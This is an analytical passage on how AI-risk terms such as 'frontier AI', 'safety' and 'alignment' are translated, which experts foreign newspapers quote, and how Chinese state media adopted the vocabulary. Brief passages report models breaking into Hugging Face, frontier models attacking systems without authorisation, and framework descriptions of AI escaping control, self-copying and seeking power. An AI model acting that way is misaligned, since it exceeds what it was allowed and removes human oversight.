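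A French newspaper that had been translating "AI safety" as *sûreté de l'IA* can show the institute's change of name from "safety" to "security" by switching to *sécurité*. In a newspaper that had already been using *sécurité de l'IA*, the old and new names are the same.

The American institute's new name was easier to translate. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Other languages have separate words for safety and standards, so foreign readers could see that the administration had dropped "safety" from the name.

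### Borders, points and borrowed sounds

"Frontier" is less common than "safety", and translators have translated it more freely. Some use a word for a border or edge, some use a word for "advanced", and others keep the English word or transliterate it.

| Language | Rendering | Based on | What the word also suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | *IA de frontera* | a border | customs and migration |
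| Portuguese | *IA de fronteira* | a border | the same, and the farming frontier in the Amazon |
| Chinese | 前沿AI (*qiányán*) | a front edge | the front line; the latest research |
| French | *IA de pointe* | being advanced (literally "of the point") | high technology; the rush hour |
| Russian | передовой ИИ (*peredovoi*) | being advanced | progressive, exemplary |
| Japanese | 最先端AI (*saisentan*) | being advanced (literally "the very tip") | high technology |
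| Japanese | フロンティアAI (*furontia*) | the sound | pioneers, new fields of business |
| German | *Frontier-KI* | the English word | the American West |

No study seems to have counted how often newspapers use each of these possible renderings, and a language can have several. In Spanish, the trade site ESMARTCITY wrote *modelos fronterizos* after the Bletchley summit, and *IA de vanguardia* (avant-garde AI) is another option.

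In Spanish, "frontier AI" can also be confused with "edge AI", an engineering term for AI that runs inside a device such as a camera or a watch, close to where the data comes from, instead of in a distant data centre. One Spanish equivalent of "edge AI" is *inteligencia artificial frontera*, which appears in the Commission d'enrichissement de la langue française's *50 termes clés de l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), a French government glossary with a Spanish column by two researchers in Madrid. Only the preposition *de* separates this from *inteligencia artificial de frontera*, which can refer to the largest models in the world.

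Translations based on "advanced" sound natural but are vague. The British government's definition limits frontier AI to the leading general-purpose models, but a French company can use *IA de pointe* to describe a hearing aid that filters out background noise. Readers who learn that a government wants to regulate *l'IA de pointe* may think the government means any AI that is new and clever.

The Chinese term for "frontier", 前沿, was a military word for the forward edge of a defensive position and is now the usual word for the front line of research. As the British summit approached, the language scholar Brigitte Nerlich searched a news database for early uses of "frontier AI". *Frontier AI* (Nerlich, 2023) reports that the phrase appeared from around 2018, with quite a few examples from Chinese news sources writing in English. In March 2018, China Daily reported that Wan Gang, the science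 minister, wanted to train people to tackle "key and frontier AI-related science issues". Wan was talking about advanced research in general and did not suggest a dangerous class of models.

"Frontier" in such reports was probably a translation of 前沿. If so, Chinese journalists had put "frontier AI" into English years before British officials adopted it, and the phrase later returned to Chinese with a narrower meaning. Chinese readers cannot tell that the meaning changed. A search of Chinese newspapers for 前沿 and AI also returns many articles that concern research laboratories and have nothing to do with the Bletchley definition.

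### Helfrich's objection

Some critics would rather drop "frontier AI" than translate it. In *The harms of terminology* (2024), Gina Helfrich of the University of Edinburgh called for people to reject the term because "frontier" carries a colonial image. In American history, the frontier was the edge of white settlement. Settlers described the land beyond it as empty or wild, although Native Americans lived there, so the word can make taking something look like discovering it.

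*How the "Frontier" Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (2024), an essay in the American socialist magazine Jacobin, similarly argues that technology companies have repeatedly used the image of the frontiersman to declare themselves "accountable to no one and no law".

The usual reply is that "frontier" only marks a position, as in "the frontier of knowledge", a phrase nobody calls colonial. In *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts*, a policy specialist writing on the Effective Altruism Forum called the term "very helpful" for discussing the most advanced models at a given moment, but warned that governance shouldn't be limited to them. "General-purpose AI", the category in the EU's AI Act, can't replace it because it includes weaker models.

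The reply explains what specialists mean by "frontier" but not why they need that word, since "the most advanced models" means the same thing without evoking settlers. Nerlich compared "frontier AI" to the drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit, because the term can suggest either pioneering work or existential danger. This double meaning may be why both companies and safety campaigners were happy to use it.

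The colonial image in "frontier" mostly disappears in translation. The French *de pointe* and the Russian *peredovoi* do not suggest territory to conquer, and Chinese has a separate word, 边疆 (*biānjiāng*), for a remote border region. Japanese *furontia* still evokes American pioneers, but usually admirable ones, and Japan's own settlement of Hokkaido, the land of the Ainu, is called *kaitaku* instead.

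It survives best in Latin America, though with a different history. In Chile, *La Frontera* is the traditional name of a southern region where first the Spanish and then the Chilean state confronted the Mapuche. In Brazil, *fronteira agrícola* is the line where ranches and soya fields advance into the forest. A Brazilian columnist could make Helfrich's point about *IA de fronteira* without mentioning the United States, while a French columnist would first have to introduce the English word and then explain why it is offensive.

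Translations that lose the image of a frontier are more open to a different objection, that the term sounds like praise. *IA de pointe* does, like the Japanese government's *saisentan*, and it conveys none of the danger in the 2023 definition of "frontier AI" by Anderljung and colleagues.

### Terminology bodies

Several countries have official or semi-official bodies that could settle such questions. They collect new foreign terms, agree on equivalents and publish them with definitions, hoping that civil servants, teachers and journalists will use the same ones.

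France's Commission d'enrichissement de la langue française (Commission for the Enrichment of the French Language) works under the prime minister. A group of specialists proposes a term, the commission examines it and consults its partners, and the Académie française must approve it. After a second examination and the approval of the minister concerned, the government publishes the term in the Journal officiel, its legal gazette. State employees must then use the term, but newspapers don't have to.

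The commission timed its booklet of 50 AI terms for the year of the Paris summit. Paul de Sinety, the official in charge of French language policy, wrote in the preface that the terms arrived *à point nommé* (just when needed). The booklet includes "deepfake", "chatbot" and "data swamp" (a store of data too disorganized to use), but not "alignment", "AI safety" or "frontier AI". French politicians use *alignement* anyway. In October 2025 a senator proposed making it a strategic objective for Europe (Paoli-Gagin (2025), in *Proposition de résolution européenne*).

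One of the rulings affects "frontier AI" indirectly. Anderljung and colleagues defined frontier models as highly capable "foundation models", which are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. The Commission d'enrichissement de la langue française advises against the literal translation, *modèle de fondation*, and recommends *modèle génératif*. A journalist who followed this advice would describe the models by their ability to generate text or images, while the English definition emphasizes broad training data and adaptability.

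Quebec has its own language body, the Office québécois de la langue française (OQLF). Its first AI vocabulary, announced in its *Innovant et actuel* (2018), covered 85 concepts, and the version published on 7 May 2026 covers more than 200. The OQLF's rulings don't always match those of Paris. A professor in Sherbrooke lists some of his favourite terms on the blog tdhock, and three common ones differ between Quebec and Paris.

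| English | France | Quebec |
|---|---|---|
| foundation model | *modèle génératif* | *modèle de fondation* |
| prompt | *instruction*, *instruction générative* | *requête* |
| deepfake | *infox vidéo*, *vidéotox* | *hypertrucage* |

The professor's list includes *complaisance* for "sycophancy", a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear, but not "alignment" or "frontier AI". The list is only a selection, so the full vocabulary may contain them. The OQLF's older entry for *alignement* defines it as bringing the axes of machine parts into line, and explains how to align a motor with a pump.

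Spain's FundéuRAE, a foundation backed by the news agency EFE and the Royal Spanish Academy, has closer ties to newsrooms. It publishes short daily recommendations for journalists and chose *inteligencia artificial* as its word of the year for 2022. It does not appear to have ruled on *IA de frontera* or on how to separate the two meanings of *seguridad*. If it did, EFE could follow the ruling in its own reports the same day, and subscribers in Latin America would copy it.

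China's national committee for scientific and technical terms has more formal authority, because the government expects news organisations and universities to use the terms the committee approves. The committee could in principle distinguish AI safety from AI security, as Chinese nuclear experts do with 安全 and 安保, but it doesn't seem to have done so.

Newspapers have a mixed record of following such bodies. In French, *logiciel* replaced "software" so thoroughly that few people remember it was an official recommendation. *Mot-dièse*, the official word for "hashtag" since 2013, never caught on. The commission's report on 2023, available on the government site Vie publique, devotes a chapter to whether its terms have come into use, including *mot-dièse*. French newspapers still commonly write "chatbot" and "deepfake", and the official *dialogueur* for "chatbot" would puzzle many of their readers.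 Quebec's media seem more willing to use the official terms. *Hypertrucage*, for "deepfake", is common there, and the Gouvernement du Québec's *Les mots de l'année* (2026) includes it among the words that marked 2025.

Apparently nobody has measured whether newspapers adopt official AI terms. Timing probably affects whether they do. The French commission gave the media its words for the new sports before the 2024 Olympics, when reporters needed them and had few habits to break. It is too late to do the same for "AI safety", because French journalists have been writing *sécurité de l'IA* since at least 2023.

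## Which experts are quoted

When no terminology body has settled on a word, a reporter may use the quoted expert's word. The choice of expert can also change what the story is about. In *IA* (El Universal, Mexico, 24 September 2026), Juárez Bautista reported that people were losing control of decisions about AI because big corporations were so eager to compete. The scientists who held this view wanted to limit the technology, not halt it. Coxon had also warned of losing control, but he meant control of the machines rather than of decisions about them.

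Experts in this coverage usually have one of four roles. An imported authority is an internationally known figure quoted in translation, such as Bengio, Amodei or Geoffrey Hinton, a British-born pioneer of neural networks who won a Nobel Prize in 2024. A local explainer, typically an academic such as Mexico's Alexandro López González, tells readers what the news means. A local sceptic says the fear is exaggerated. A local advocate, such as a member of CeSIA in Paris, thinks the danger is real and wants the country to act.

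### Why the foreign name comes first

News agencies supply quotations from foreign experts ready to print. An agency's reporters have already found the expert, obtained the quotation and added a job title, and the agency may also have translated the text. On 15 September, Digital Journal in Canada published AFP's English explainer "Doomers and boosters" online at 1:20 a.m. GMT. eNCA followed at 4 a.m. GMT, which is 6 a.m. in Johannesburg and too early to reach most professors by phone.

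To quote someone local, a journalist has to know who works on the subject, reach them and judge whether they understand it. An AI expert who specializes in medical imaging may never have read anything about alignment. Most countries have no service to help with this, but some do. Spain's Science Media Centre, for example, collects scientists' comments on the news and sends them to journalists free of charge.

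Agencies also interview less famous experts, whose quotes then appear in other countries' news. For its explainer of 19 September, EFE asked four scientists why AI was slipping away, out of whose hands, and whether there was a real risk that it would extinguish humanity. ABC Color ran the explainer in Paraguay, so its readers heard from experts chosen in Madrid.

In October 2025, *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025) gave separate answers from five experts at Australian institutions, three of whom said no. The Week (2025) ran the same text for Indian readers under the same title. The text begins with Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance of human extinction within three decades, so an expert from outside Australia framed the question that the panel answered.

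The three-to-two result could have been different if the editor had invited other people, and a yes-or-no question doesn't show how likely each person thinks the danger is. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% could reasonably answer either way.

### The thirteen people in AFP's explainer

AFP's explainer is a useful baseline because newspapers in many countries could print the same list of names. It mentions 13 people, including Elon Musk and the investor Peter Thiel, both only in passing. AFP doesn't say where Bengio or LeCun works. The information in the last column is not from AFP's article.

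| Person | Camp | AFP's description | Works in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | doomers | co-founder of Anthropic | United States |
| Geoffrey Hinton | doomers | former Google researcher | Canada |
| Yoshua Bengio | doomers | computer scientist | Canada |
| Max Tegmark | doomers | MIT physicist, head of the Future of Life Institute | United States |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | doomers | self-taught theorist | United States |
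| Elon Musk | doomers | first investor in OpenAI | United States |
| Marc Andreessen | accelerationists | head of a venture capital firm | United States |
| David Sacks | accelerationists | former White House AI czar | United States |
| Garry Tan | accelerationists | head of the start-up incubator Y Combinator | United States |
| Jensen Huang | accelerationists | head of Nvidia | United States |
| Peter Thiel | accelerationists | "tech figure" | United States |
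| Yann LeCun | accelerationists | winner of the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio | United States and France |
| Sam Altman | cautious middle | head of OpenAI | United States |

Twelve of the 13 experts work mainly in North America. LeCun may be the exception, because he teaches in New York but the company he founded after leaving Meta has its headquarters in Paris.

All 13 people named by the agency, which writes for readers worldwide, are men. The main picture in McQue's guide for NPR, published eleven days later for an American audience, showed a slightly wider range of people. It included two women, Gebru and the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, along with Hinton, Amodei, Sacks and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump.

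AFP's placing of LeCun may mislead readers into thinking that doubting the danger is mainly a business position. The agency describes the accelerationists as people who "also make their fortunes on its success", and most of those it names are investors or executives who oppose regulation. LeCun comes last, after the words "Also worth noting". He is the only one in the group that AFP presents as disagreeing with Hinton and Bengio as a fellow scientist.

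More of the 13 people on the list work in the United States than were born there. Nine were born elsewhere, which gives editors an easy way to make the story local. Huang was born in Taiwan and Tegmark in Sweden. Musk was born in Pretoria and Sacks in Cape Town, but eNCA, a South African broadcaster, ran AFP's text without mentioning either birthplace.

### Five countries in September

A few articles from Spain, Brazil, Quebec, Guatemala and Colombia can illustrate who gets quoted, but they are not a representative sample. Except in Quebec, the counts cover only headlines, summaries and opening paragraphs, so they would not include a local expert quoted further down.

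In Spain, Arrilucea (2026) wrote *La carrera de la IA genera pánico entre sus creadores* for Público the day after Coxon resigned. The headline and summary include one foreign voice, Coxon's, and no Spanish one. They present his resignation as the latest in a series.

The same day, the Brazilian magazine Veja published *O medo que OpenAI e Anthropic discutem longe dos holofotes* (Machado da Costa, 2026) in its economics section. The summary quotes two people from abroad and no Brazilians. It identifies Coxon only as a former researcher at "the two giants" and Hubinger as a *líder* (leader) at Anthropic. Veja evidently expected its readers to recognise the companies but not the people.

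In Quebec, Noovo Info's AFP explainer of 11 September reported the views of three foreign experts, Russell, Coxon and Hubinger. The main expert was in California, although Bengio works in Montreal, where Noovo Info is based.

Guatemala's Prensa Libre published three articles within about seven hours on 14 September:

- At 9:16 a.m. came Prensa Libre's *¿La IA es una amenaza real o hay exageración?* (2026). The headline promises the three positions that divide "the experts", but neither it nor the summary names one. The newspaper filed the article under international news with the tag "MIT", so at least one source was probably American.
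- At 12:18 p.m. the agency feed brought the translation of McMahon's explainer, BBC News Mundo's *Por qué hay preocupaciones de que la IA pueda amenazar* (2026). The headline and summary name nobody, and the two main voices in the text are Coxon and Hubinger.
- At 4:18 p.m. the feed brought BBC News Mundo's *Qué significa desacelerar el desarrollo de la IA* (2026), with one imported voice, Amodei, in the headline as the head of Anthropic who wants to slow down. According to the summary, slowing down is far from easy.

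The Colombian magazine Semana had its own reporter on the story, but its article *¿La IA acabará con la humanidad?* (19 September 2026) opens with three foreign sources, Coxon, Hubinger and Hinton, and no Colombian. It supports Hubinger's 10% estimate with Hinton's comment to the BBC programme Newsnight that the figure did not seem wild. The headline also mentions Trump and Pope Leo XIV, who was born in Chicago but is a citizen of Peru and was a bishop there.

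Semana's opening contains two errors that a computer scientist in Bogotá could have caught, whatever their view of the danger. Coxon had written that the companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence, but Semana reported him as warning that it already exists. Hubinger's estimate covered the next decade, but Semana quoted him as saying *antes de que termine la década* (before the decade ends), which shortens ten years to about four.

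None of these headlines or summaries names a local expert. Articles built around panels of experts tended to come later. EFE published one on 19 September and El Universal on the 24th, and *Expertos desestiman pánico apocalíptico sobre la inteligencia artificial* (Márquez, 2026) appeared in Venezuela on the 28th. The experts in Márquez's summary warn that fear of superintelligence hides more immediate risks. The delay may arise because journalists print the agency's quotations first and call experts themselves when they have time, but there are too few dates here to establish that.

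### Who speaks about AI risk in European newspapers

Researchers have counted sources more carefully, though for an earlier period. In *Rethinking the Relation between Media and Their Audience* (Journalism and Media, 2024), González-Arias and López-García studied Le Soir (French-speaking Belgium), El País (Spain), Le Figaro (France) and Público (the Portuguese newspaper, not the Spanish one). They searched a press database for every article from January 2024 that mentioned artificial intelligence and found 290. They chose January because that is when newspapers publish their reviews and forecasts.

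The two researchers read the articles for statements about risks to people and found 271. For each, they noted the harm and who made the statement, either the article's author or a source the author cited. They discussed doubtful cases and grouped similar labels into 14 categories of risk and seven groups of voices. The voices were authors, researchers and experts, public institutions, politicians, technology companies, foreign media and agencies, and a small remaining group that included readers and the Pope.

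The newspapers differed considerably in whose statements they published. Researchers and experts made 38% of the statements in Le Soir, twice their share in Le Figaro. Politicians made 17% in Le Figaro and none in Le Soir. Technology companies made 11% in Le Figaro and 9% in El País, but none in the Portuguese newspaper, where the articles' own authors made 45%.

The risks mentioned also differed between newspapers. Manipulation of public opinion made up 42% of the risks in Le Figaro and 10% in Le Soir. Threats to human survival fell under a broad category called "general disarray and uncertainty", which made up only 2% in Le Figaro. González-Arias and López-García give the category's share in El País as 22% in one place and 25% in another. One of their examples comes from Público, which quoted a foreign authority, former California governor Jerry Brown, comparing the world's leaders to people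 on the Titanic.

The newspapers contributed only about 68 statements each on average, so Le Figaro's 2% is probably one or two statements. González-Arias and López-García conclude that national contexts influence which risks and voices appear, but they studied one newspaper per country, so they cannot tell whether Le Figaro's results reflect France or the newspaper's conservative outlook. They recommend a wider sample.

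González-Arias and López-García categorize sources by what they do, not where they live, so the study cannot show how many of the people quoted lived abroad. Hinton and a professor in Liège would both count as researchers. Foreign media and news agencies made up a low share of sources everywhere, which the two take as a sign that the newspapers depended little on outside sources. They may underestimate that dependence, because if a newspaper took a Hinton quotation from an AFP report, the coding would presumably credit a researcher and not the agency.

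In *Artificial intelligence in the public debate*, García-Orosa, González-Arias and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,705 articles that six Spanish outlets published between December 2022 and November 2023, the first year of ChatGPT. They searched the articles for the word *riesgo* (risk) and kept 547 passages that made clear who or what was in danger. The largest group of passages (27.7%) concerned risks to civilisation and humanity, but this group included autonomous weapons and disinformation campaigns as well as extinction.

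| Voice | Share of mentions |
|---|---|
| Media and journalists | 28.6% |
| Governments and regulators | 25.6% |
| Companies | 21.5% |
| Academics and experts | 15.9% |
| Public and users | 4.6% |
| Non-governmental organisations | 3.8% |

The last row covers campaign groups, where local advocates often work. Academics had four times the share of these groups, and companies had more than five times. But these categories also don't show nationality. The researchers' example of an academic voice is Bostrom, then at Oxford, calling AI possibly the greatest existential risk.

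Some of the study's details call for caution. It reports 111 passages on the website El Confidencial with the word "risk" and 282 in which the word referred to AI, but the second group should be part of the first. It also connects a peak in May 2023 with the extinction statement, which came out on 30 May and could have affected only two days of that month's coverage. Hinton's departure from Google at the start of May may explain more of the peak.

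García-Orosa and colleagues also quote people who played down the danger. One of them, Óscar Cordón, a professor of AI at the University of Granada, compared worrying about superintelligence to "worrying about overpopulation on Mars". He was repeating a joke that the American computer scientist Andrew Ng had been making since 2015. Foreign arguments can therefore enter a country's news through local experts as well as through repeated foreign reports.

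Most of the other sceptics in the study came from abroad, including Bill Gates, the American researcher Melanie Mitchell and Nick Clegg, a former British politician who then worked for Meta. El Confidencial published Mitchell's remarks in Spain by translating a Wall Street Journal article. The same article quoted Tegmark, who disagrees with her about the danger. Newspapers can therefore cover both sides of the argument without interviewing anyone in their own country.

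A Chilean project that supported García-Orosa and colleagues is comparing how the press in Chile and Spain presents AI risks over time. The project could be more useful for studying which experts are quoted if the researchers record where each source works. Chilean and Spanish newspapers share a language and some agency reports, so differences between them would be harder to attribute to translation.

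### Experts who are both local and international

Bengio is a foreign expert in Bogotá but a local one in Montreal, where he founded Mila. This should make a Quebec journalist's work easier, because he speaks French and can choose between *alignement* and a paraphrase himself. But his September 2026 essay in TIME was in English, so a Quebec newspaper had to translate any passage it wanted to quote.

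Quebec journalists knew Bengio long before he began warning about extinction. *Entraîner l'actualité*, by Dandurand, Blottière and colleagues, examines Canadian coverage of the enthusiasm for AI from 2012 to 2021, when Montreal became an international centre of the field. In *Freezing out* (2023), three members of the team, Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge, ask why the established media conveyed so little of the controversy found in research and policy debates. They observe that mainstream coverage often seems to put AI's benefits and economic potential ahead of its drawbacks. They use "freezing out" for the processes that turn AI into a "cold controversy", a dispute that hardly reaches the news.

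ChatGPT appeared after those years, and in 2023 Bengio became one of the best-known people warning about AI. Reporters who had once interviewed him about Montreal's success could now interview him about AI's dangers. It is unclear whether his change of message made Quebec's coverage more critical. He also has local opponents, including Dhanya Sridhar, a fellow member of Mila who objected to the extinction statement.

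LeCun, the best-known French expert, grew up near Paris and has spent years calling the warnings of Hinton and Bengio overblown. All three shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, so French journalists can quote a French-speaking sceptic as eminent as Hinton. If newspapers prefer compatriots, those in Quebec should more often present the fear of extinction as a local scientist's warning, while those in France should more often include a local scientist's rebuttal. Nobody seems to have compared coverage in the two places. A fair count would also have to include French advocates such as CeSIA, who are less famous than LeCun but may be easier to reach.

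Chinese scientists have a different double role. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University signed the extinction statement in 2023. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua, signed the call to prohibit superintelligence in October 2025. Their signatures suggest to readers abroad that the worry is not only American, and they could also act as advocates at home by explaining in their own words, in Chinese, what they signed in English. But newspapers have to ask them for a quotation, and AFP's list of 13 includes nobody who works in China.

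### Does a local voice help?

A local advocate could make existential risk more credible by showing that someone outside California's AI industry takes it seriously. Readers may suspect Amodei of advertising his product, but a professor in Guatemala City has no financial stake in it. The professor can also explain what the danger has to do with Guatemala, which Hubinger is unlikely to do.

But once a newspaper treats the danger as a local question, it may look for a local person to deny it. Journalists like to hear both sides, and an objection from a respected compatriot can be harder to dismiss than one from Andreessen. Giving both sides equal space can mislead readers, as it did in reporting on climate change. In *Balance as Bias* (2004), Maxwell and Jules Boykoff found that slightly more than half of the articles they studied in leading American newspapers gave roughly equal attention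 to human and natural causes of global warming, although scientists largely agreed on human ones. AI researchers disagree far more about extinction, though, so a local sceptic may give readers a more accurate picture of expert opinion than a series of foreign warnings would.

Counting sources shows who was quoted but not what readers believed, so it can't settle which effect is stronger. Researchers could test this with an experiment that gives Colombian readers the same warning in four versions: one from an American, one from a Colombian, one from a Colombian with a Colombian sceptic replying, and one with an American sceptic replying. The fourth version is needed to separate the effect of disagreement from the effect of nationality. They could then ask readers how likely they thought a catastrophe was and, separately, whether Colombia's government should do anything about it. A local expert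 might change readers' views on government action without changing how likely they think a catastrophe is.

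## How the vocabulary entered Chinese official language and state media

Editors in China have less freedom than editors in Bogotá, who can print one professor's word for "alignment" this week and another's next week. The Communist Party fixes the wording of important policies in set phrases called *tifa* (提法, formulations), which officials and state media repeat. In *Doing Things with Words in Chinese Politics* (1992), the Swedish sinologist Michael Schoenhals showed how much effort the Party puts into choosing these phrases. A new phrase can signal a new policy, so officials and foreign diplomats compare each speech with the last one.

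Leaders' own words are the most tightly controlled. Xinhua, the state news agency, issues the authorised text of Xi Jinping's speeches, and newspapers print it without changes. Writers of technical articles have more freedom to choose their wording, which may be why state media use one stock phrase for keeping AI under human control but several for existential risk.

### From research papers to policy

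New terms rarely originate with senior officials. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* uses the phrase "world of ideas" for the thinkers who give officials problems to worry about and words to describe them. The phrase comes from Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank.

The vocabulary can pass into Chinese through few intermediaries, as "extreme risk" did. In May 2024 the American journal *Science* published Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which lists an "irreversible loss of human control" among the dangers. Three of the co-authors, Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue Lan, work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and the university published a full Chinese translation with 极端风险 (*jíduān fēngxiǎn*, extreme risk) in the title. In July 2026 Xue, who also runs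 Tsinghua's institute for international AI governance, discussed the risks of AI in the People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, in an interview that Pekingnology (2026) translated into English.

Chinese scholars had been using the English vocabulary since at least 2023. A Chinese AI ethics institute published *Avoiding catastrophic risks for healthy development of AI* in English on 5 June 2023, six days after the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement. The paper takes up the statement's comparison of AI risk with pandemics and nuclear war. It accepts that a superintelligence might see people as ants and threaten their survival, but considers the dangers of present-day AI more urgent.

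Translation can broaden a term's meaning. Yao Xu and Zhang Ao (2024), in *人工智能生存性风险*, translated existential risk as 生存性风险, a variant of the usual "survival risk". They traced most of its present forms to AI with the wrong goals, which they blamed for social problems including unemployment, and placed human extinction at the far end of the scale. Bostrom's definition would cover only that far end. Other writers kept the vocabulary but disputed the argument. Su and Jia (2025), in *跨越核技术类比陷阱*, wrote of frontier AI and "major risks" but warned against treating AI like nuclear weapons, because the technologies work differently and a Cold War model leaves out every country except the two rivals.

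"Major risk" (重大风险) was already a Party phrase. Officials have used it for years to describe local government debt, unstable banks and epidemics, so a ministry that hears of a "major risk" from AI knows what kind of response the leadership expects.

### Policy documents and joint statements, 2017 to 2025

The table lists notable uses. Earlier ones may exist, since no study seems to have dated the first appearance of each term.

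| Date | Text | Who issued it | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | New Generation AI Development Plan | State Council (China's cabinet) | 安全、可靠、可控 (safe, reliable and controllable) |
| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | Chinese government | 始终处于人类控制之下 (always under human control) |
| March 2024 | Beijing statement, International Dialogues on AI Safety | Chinese and foreign scientists | 灾难性甚至生存性风险 (catastrophic or even existential risks) |
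| September 2024 | AI Safety Governance Framework | national cybersecurity standards committee | 脱离控制 (escaping control) |
| July 2025 | Frontier AI Risk Management Framework | Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | 失控风险 (loss-of-control risks) |
| July 2025 | Shanghai statement, International Dialogues on AI Safety | Chinese and foreign scientists | 对齐 (alignment), in the title |
| September 2025 | AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | national cybersecurity standards committee | 威胁人类生存发展的失控风险 (loss-of-control risks that threaten human survival and development) |

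China launched the Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before the Bletchley summit, at a forum for countries in its Belt and Road infrastructure programme. A government expert committee had already used the initiative's phrase about human control in ethical guidelines in 2021, when few people outside the field were discussing superintelligence.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together Chinese and Western scientists, including Yao, Bengio and Hinton. The organisers publish each statement in English and Chinese, so Chinese reporters can quote it without translating. At the Beijing meeting, the scientists proposed red lines, including a ban on AI systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, helps connect these discussions with Chinese practice. Its framework with the Shanghai AI Laboratory,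 a state-backed research institute, lists loss of control alongside misuse, accidents and systemic risks, much as the British government did in 2023.

The standards committee's wording became stronger between 2024 and 2025. The 2024 framework described AI escaping control as a future possibility, in which a system might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with people for power. The 2025 version made preventing loss of control one of its basic principles. It also mentioned value alignment and connected loss of control with human survival, so its readers would have found the central claim of the 2026 *Qiushi* essay familiar.

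失控 (*shīkòng*) is the everyday word for a car skidding or a crowd getting out of hand. The English phrase "loss of control" describes something that happens to people, but in Chinese the AI is usually the subject of the verb, which makes the sentence shorter and leaves out who was supposed to be in charge. In the 2025 framework, the committee also used the word for knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons getting into the wrong hands, which a person could cause without any AI disobeying anyone. A search for 失控 would therefore count this meaning as well as AI escaping human control.

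### State media in 2026

On 9 January 2026 the People's Daily printed *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (2026), a dialogue about superintelligence between the paper's commentator Peng Fei and Zeng Yi, the scientist who had signed the extinction statement. The state-run site Huanqiu also carried it (Peng and Zeng, 2026). Zeng used 对齐 and doubted that today's method of training AI on human feedback would work on a superintelligence. He said he would rather slow down slightly than lead society into a danger that was 万劫不复. This Buddhist idiom means "beyond recovery for ten thousand ages" and conveys the permanence in Bostrom's definition better than 生存风险 does.

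When OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face in July, the incident gave state media an occasion to use the vocabulary. In *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, published on the website of the Party journal *Qiushi*, Zhong Yan (2026) asked who should take the blame if AI gets out of control. Zhong compared the models to an exam candidate who climbs out of the room and searches the teacher's office for the answers. Zhong also retold Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine that turns the earth into paper clips, and quoted Hinton, Musk and LeCun on how real the danger is. The commentary criticised American policy for paying too little attention to safety and the European Union for regulating so strictly that it held back innovation. Zhong ended by recommending measures including guardrails for large models and clear limits on what AI agents may decide.

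In October a Xinhua newspaper published a calmer article by Hu Naying, an official at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute. *AI越界警示* (Hu, 2026) reported that the institute had repeated such tests itself and had seen some frontier models attack real systems without authorisation. Hu thought the incidents did not prove that AI was generally out of control, let alone conscious. She used 安全对齐 (safety alignment) as an ordinary technical term, and wanted researchers to extend alignment from what models write to what they do.

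### The *Qiushi* essay

*Qiushi* (求是, "seeking truth") is the theory journal of the Party's Central Committee. Officials read it to learn how to talk about policy. On 16 November 2026 it published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"; Qing Yuan, 2026). Qing Yuan is probably a pen name.

The sentence that foreigners noticed comes about a quarter of the way through, after passages on deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Qing Yuan introduces it as still more alarming, and it contains most of the English-language argument about AI takeover.

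| Chinese | Literal meaning | English idea |
|---|---|---|
| 前沿模型 | front-edge models | frontier AI |
| 脱离人类约束的迹象 | signs of escaping human constraints | loss of control |
| 智能爆发 | an eruption of intelligence | intelligence explosion |
| 与人类预期不一致的目标 | goals inconsistent with human expectations | misalignment |
| 威胁人类生存 | threatening human survival | existential risk |

Neither 失控 ("loss of control") nor 对齐 ("alignment") appears in the essay. Qing Yuan paraphrased both terms, perhaps because many of the journal's readers work in provincial offices and have never trained a model. In one sentence, Qing Yuan writes with decreasing certainty that signs of escape already exist, that AI may develop unexpected goals, and that a threat to survival might even appear.

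Qing Yuan gave no source for any of this and named no incident or scientist. Elsewhere the essay cites the World Bank for the finding that a few developed countries have 87% of large models, 86% of AI start-ups and 91% of venture capital in the field, and it quotes Xi's speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July. The missing source matters mainly because it marks a change from July, when Zhong attributed the idea of a threat to human survival to Musk and then quoted LeCun's objection. In November *Qiushi* printed the idea without a foreign name or an opposing view.

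Qing Yuan then used the danger to argue for diplomacy, writing that no country can deal with these risks alone because they cross borders quickly. The rest of the essay is mainly about governance and development. Qing Yuan complained that international talks are slow and fragmented, and that "certain countries" impose export controls and form exclusive clubs outside the United Nations. Qing Yuan's proposals included shared safety technology, computing power and training for poorer countries, and a larger role for the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China set up in Shanghai in 2026. The essay also proposed that governments begin with uncontroversial subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief.

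Qing Yuan's proposal resembles alignment expressed in Party language. Qing wanted people to shape AI's values with 全人类共同价值 (the common values of all humanity), a phrase Xi uses partly as an alternative to the "universal values" promoted by Western governments. At least for readers who accept the Party's account of what humanity has in common, the phrase specifies whose values AI should have.

Eleven days later, *Qiushi* reissued the first part on its website as *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), with the sentence about survival unchanged. This version left out the sections on remedies but linked to the original.

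*Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post by jacquesthibs (2026), reports that Sheehan considered this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in so authoritative an outlet. The qualification about the outlet matters because the 2025 framework had already connected loss of control with human survival, and Zeng had used more dramatic words in the People's Daily. But the framework came from a standards committee, and Zeng was a scientist giving his opinion. Even so, some readers read the essay as the journal's own view and saw no change in policy.

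### Adoption or existing aims

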